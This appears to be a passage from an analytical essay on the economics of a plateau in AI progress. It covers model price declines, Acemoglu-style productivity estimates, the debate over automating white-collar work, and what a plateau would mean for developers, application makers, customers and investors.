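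If the best models stopped improving, prices could fall faster, because developers could still train small models to match today's large ones. But the decline would soon slow to less than 13-fold a year, because that figure averages new levels of performance with old ones, and no new levels would appear. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

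| Yearly fall | What it assumes | Price of a $1 task after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Frozen files and cheaper chips only | 43 cents | 12 cents |
| 4.7-fold | Frozen frontier, at the rate for two-year-old levels | 4.5 cents | 0.04 cents |
| 13-fold | New and better models keep arriving | 0.6 cents | 0.0003 cents |

The middle row may be too optimistic over five years, since the rate could keep slowing. The rate would also depend on why progress stopped. If researchers had run out of ideas, they would probably struggle to make models cheaper too. If the cause were an electricity shortage or an agreed limit on ability, they would still have good reason to look for savings.

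The 13-fold figure also varies by subject. It is seven- to tenfold a year in games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling* (2026) notes that the figure isn't an average price. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr added that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy. A plateau could end that subsidy, because investors who no longer expected a better model might want profits immediately. Prices could then rise before they fell again.

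Another commenter, Mira, argued that the price of finished work falls far more slowly, because it includes retries, checks and the person who signs off. Suppose drafting a document with a model costs $1, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it. The total is $21. If the drafting cost drops to one cent, the total is $20.01, a saving of less than 5 per cent.

Cheap models matter far more for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic. Such jobs need a model that is good enough and cheap enough to run thousands of times, not the best model. At the prices Roodman and Bye give, 10,000 science questions cost $3,000 with o3 and $4 with Luna. A small research group that might never spend $3,000 on them would readily spend $4.

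### The standard arithmetic

Economists often estimate the gain from AI by multiplying three numbers:

gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that making a task cheaper raises total output in proportion to the task's share of the economy. If accounting is 1 per cent of the economy and becomes 20 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2 per cent more with the same resources.

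The best-known use of this formula is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 working paper, published the following year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, took about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed, 23 per cent of those as worth automating within ten years, and an average saving of 14.4 per cent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. The abstract of the working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives the same figure as an upper limit. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while many others depend on context and have no objective measure of success. After allowing for this, he forecast a gain of less than 0.53 per cent.

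This forecast is based on older models. Acemoglu took a 27 per cent saving in labour costs from experiments with AI tools that predate GPT-4, and reduced it to 14.4 per cent because labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task. The 23 per cent came from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system, whereas a language model that already exists costs cents per task.

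Falling prices mainly raise the share of tasks worth automating. If that share rises from 23 to 80 per cent and nothing else changes, the gain is 2.3 per cent.

| Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Average saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 23 per cent | 14.4 per cent | 0.66 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 14.4 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 80 per cent | 14.4 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
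| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 30 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 80 per cent | 30 per cent | 9.6 per cent |

Cheaper models alone can't increase the gain much. Even if every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's estimates of the share of tasks exposed and the savings on each would limit the gain to 2.9 per cent. A larger gain would require AI to help with more tasks or save more on each. Better software and reorganised work could achieve some of that with existing models, but better models would do so more directly.

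In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, a 2.3 per cent gain is worth about $690 billion a year, which would be an enormous return for any one industry. Spread over ten years, the gain is a little over 0.2 per cent a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

The surveys of working hours suggest that Acemoglu's inputs are already out of date. He assumed a saving of 27 per cent on the tasks AI affects, and expected it to affect 4.6 per cent of tasks after ten years (20 per cent times 23 per cent). The surveys imply a similar saving, about a quarter of the time, but on roughly 8 per cent of American work, so AI already seems to have reached nearly twice the share he expected. Labour is a little over half of costs, so the gain would now be about 1.2 per cent, provided that workers are right about the hours they save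 and use them well.

### Why other estimates are higher

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and projects a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035, more than twice his 0.66 per cent. Exposure accounts for most of the difference. Penn Wharton counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that AI could substantially affect about 40 per cent of the economy. Doubling Acemoglu's exposure estimate of 20 per cent would by itself raise his result to 1.3 per cent.

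The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also put different inputs into the framework in 2024. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, or roughly 7 per cent over a decade. No plausible change to one input explains a tenfold difference from Acemoglu's estimate. If every exposed task were worth automating, the gain would be only 4.3 times as large, so a tenfold difference also requires much greater exposure or savings.

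Even if AI did all the labour in a task for free, the task's cost would fall only by labour's share, about 53 per cent in Acemoglu's figures. A forecast of larger gains has to assume that AI also saves buildings, equipment or materials, or creates something new.

The formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work, so its biggest omission is new products. If a frozen model helped discover a drug, the formula wouldn't include the patients' extra years of life. It doesn't include the proofs of 2026 either. Existing models would continue to produce some of this value in a freeze, because researchers have tried them on only a small share of the problems the models might solve. Nobody can reliably estimate how much that would be worth, so even the larger results in the table could be too low.

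### The dispute over white-collar work

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, make the strongest version of the deployment claim. In May 2025 they told Patel on his podcast that white-collar work could be automated within about five years even if AI progress totally stalled. Bricken thought automating this work would be worth the money even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data, and thought the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries paid for such work.

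Douglas also described how it might work. If a developer could first train a model on screen recordings of people working, the model would learn to get through long tasks well enough to reach a result. Reinforcement learning could then reward results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. Patel asked whether long tasks would slow training, since the model has to finish one before it gets a score. Bricken replied that models could practise just the hard parts, as people do. Douglas conceded that some fields have a natural speed limit, such as biology, where experiments can't run faster than cells grow.

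Whether training a model for an occupation pays off depends heavily on how many people work in it. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people at $80,000 a year, and a developer spends $500 million on recordings, practice tasks and training. If the model does a quarter of the work, it replaces $2 billion of wages a year, and the investment pays for itself within months. In an occupation of 2,000 people at the same salary, it would replace only $40 million a year, and the investment would take more than 12 years to recover. Douglas's argument is convincing for accountants and customer-service staff, but less so for the many small professions, unless skills carry over between them or data collection gets much cheaper.

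Patel (2025) replied in June that if progress stopped, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected AI to do many tasks but not to take over whole jobs, because models can't learn a job as they do it. He thought more data wouldn't change this much. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, also doubted there would be massive automation without further progress. But he thought some additional training would solve the podcast tasks that had frustrated Patel, and that something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding AI back from most useful work.

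Patel's limit still allows for a large gain. If white-collar pay is 60 per cent of all wages (an assumption) and labour is 53 per cent of costs, a quarter of white-collar work is worth about 8 per cent of the economy. A gain of that size would be 12 times Acemoglu's forecast, but it would require AI to do the work almost for free and the displaced workers to find equally productive jobs. A gain of a few per cent is compatible with Patel's claim that a stalled AI would not transform the economy.

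Douglas and Bricken used "totally stalled" to mean that methods stop improving while new models can still be trained. Training on recordings of accountants produces a new model that is better at accounting than any before it. Their forecast depends on such new models, which this thought experiment rules out. If the models themselves were frozen, the recordings could serve only as examples or instructions for an existing model. Patel had tried this on a small scale, with disappointing results. The two sides still disagree about what more data would achieve, but not about whether the models of May 2025 could have done most office work as they were.

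The 18 months since then don't settle the question, because progress didn't stop. Douglas and Bricken also expected that by the end of 2026 agents would use a computer reliably enough to do someone's taxes from start to finish, while Patel gave even odds for 2028. In September Astra still failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so Douglas and Bricken seem to have been somewhat too optimistic about how soon training would produce agents that could do office work reliably. That is also weak evidence against their forecast of what would happen if methods stopped improving.

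*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), from mid-November 2026, bases Patel's new forecast of superintelligence by 2030 mainly on the expectation that AI will automate AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The forecast depends entirely on models getting better, so it doesn't mean that he has changed his mind about existing models, and it doesn't support the deployment claim.

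### What a plateau would do to developers

The companies that train frontier models have the most to lose, because they are spending on the expectation that models will keep improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

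Much of this money can't be recovered. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An owner that shuts it down because demand is disappointing saves only the operating cost. A developer that has signed a contract to rent computing power for several years has a similar problem.

A plateau would also save developers money. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and a company that knew larger models would be no better could stop training them. An imaginary developer with revenue of $30 billion might spend $15 billion on running its models and $20 billion on research and training, losing $5 billion a year. If progress stopped and it cut research and training to $5 billion, it would make a profit of $10 billion.

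That profit would attract competition. Suppose rivals catch up and the developer has to halve its prices. If it sells the same amount, its revenue drops to $15 billion and it loses $5 billion again, this time with no better model coming to return it to profit.

If progress stopped, competitors might soon match the leading models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do, and Stanford HAI (2026) finds that the lead of closed models over open ones grew again in 2025. But if the leaders stopped improving, even a slow follower could eventually catch up, unless it lacked data or methods that they kept secret.

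Developers could make up for lower prices by selling more, but if prices fell by three-quarters, usage would have to quadruple to keep revenue level. CatalystNeuro expects lower prices to increase total spending on AI, as more efficient steam engines once increased the demand for coal. This may well be right for the industry as a whole, but the money would go to whoever ran the models most cheaply, which might not be the companies that paid to train them.

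New chips would add to the downward pressure on prices. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips suit this work better. Companies have already ordered many of the next chips. If those arrived during a plateau, and developers also stopped using their existing chips for large training runs, capacity might far exceed what customers wanted at current prices.

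### Application makers and customers

Companies that build products on other firms' models would have lower costs, and the models they rely on would change less. Douglas told Patel that AI start-ups constantly have to reinvent their products because each new generation of models makes the existing products obsolete. In a plateau, a company could spend two years perfecting software for insurance claims without worrying that the next model would do the job unaided. Masad welcomed the idea of a plateau in coding models for a similar reason, since it would let Replit concentrate on cost.

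Application makers would face new rivals, though. Model developers already sell their own coding agents, and Epoch AI expects them to try to compete on products if they can no longer compete on ability. An application maker would be safest if it had something a developer couldn't easily copy, such as a hospital's trust or access to its records. If several companies sold nearly the same insurance claims software, they would have to pass most of the savings on to insurers.

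Customers have the most to gain from a plateau, because they would pay less and the models they bought wouldn't be out of date within months. A cautious company now has a good reason to wait before rebuilding its work around AI, because a procedure designed for one model's weaknesses may be pointless a year later. Companies could more easily justify the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve if they expected it to last. So a plateau might speed up deployment, even though news of it would probably make some managers lose interest in AI.

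Long contracts would also make more sense if progress stopped, because prices would fall more slowly. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, points out that rapid price falls limit the appeal of subscriptions and of loyalty to one supplier. Suppose a company needs $1 million worth of AI this year, at current prices, and the same amount of AI in each of the next two years. If it fixes the price now, it pays $3 million. If it buys year by year while prices fall 4.7-fold annually, it pays about $1.3 million. If models stopped improving and prices fell only 1.5-fold a year, it would pay about $2.1 million, so a smaller discount could persuade it to sign a long contract.

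### Whether cheaper models are good enough

Frontier developers are most at risk if customers decide that a cheap model will do, and there is some evidence that they could. Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026 come from a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 79 points means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time. Few companies would pay many times more for that advantage when writing a routine email.

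Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, replied in July 2026 that the assumption behind this argument has failed ever since GPT-4. People judge what is good enough by the uses they already know. A model good enough to suggest a few lines of code in 2023 would have been useless for rewriting Bun in 2026, and nobody had planned such a rewrite until agents made it feasible. Votes on short answers are also a poor guide to long tasks, where a slightly lower error rate can decide whether an agent finishes.

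In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) adds that open models threaten frontier developers less than they appear to, because those developers are also rapidly cutting the cost of any given level of performance. A customer who wants last year's performance at a low price may therefore find it at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The record supports Ball's argument as long as progress continues. The argument is much weaker in a plateau, because customers left GPT-4 for better models, and a plateau would not produce any. Some customers would still pay for the best existing model while it kept its lead, especially for programming, but they would have less reason to do so as cheaper models caught up.

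### Social value and investors' returns

A technology can be worth a great deal to society and still lose money for the people who financed it. Suppose having a report checked is worth $50 to a company, and running the model to check it costs the developer 50 cents.

| | Developer charges $20 | Developer charges $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's gain | $30.00 | $49.00 |
| Developer's gain before training costs | $19.50 | $0.50 |
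| Total | $49.50 | $49.50 |

The total is the same at either price, but at $1 the developer may never recover its training costs. The lower price can also raise the total, because people who would pay $5 for a check but not $20 can now buy one. If competition forced prices down to running costs, existing models could add 2 or 3 per cent to the economy while the companies that built them went bankrupt.

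AI can save people time without AI companies being good investments, so a collapse in their share prices wouldn't show that AI was useless. AI executives who say a plateau would hardly matter because companies barely use the models they have may be right about their customers. But their shareholders also need them to be able to charge for that use after competitors can offer the same thing.

The two kinds of return are partly linked. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for about 60 per cent of the cost of owning and running a large data centre. They wear out or become uneconomical within years, whereas a railway built in a boom can carry trains for a century. Customers could enjoy very low prices for a while after a crash, because the chips would already be there. But the chips would eventually need replacing, and investors would pay for new ones only if prices covered at least the cost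 of replacement.
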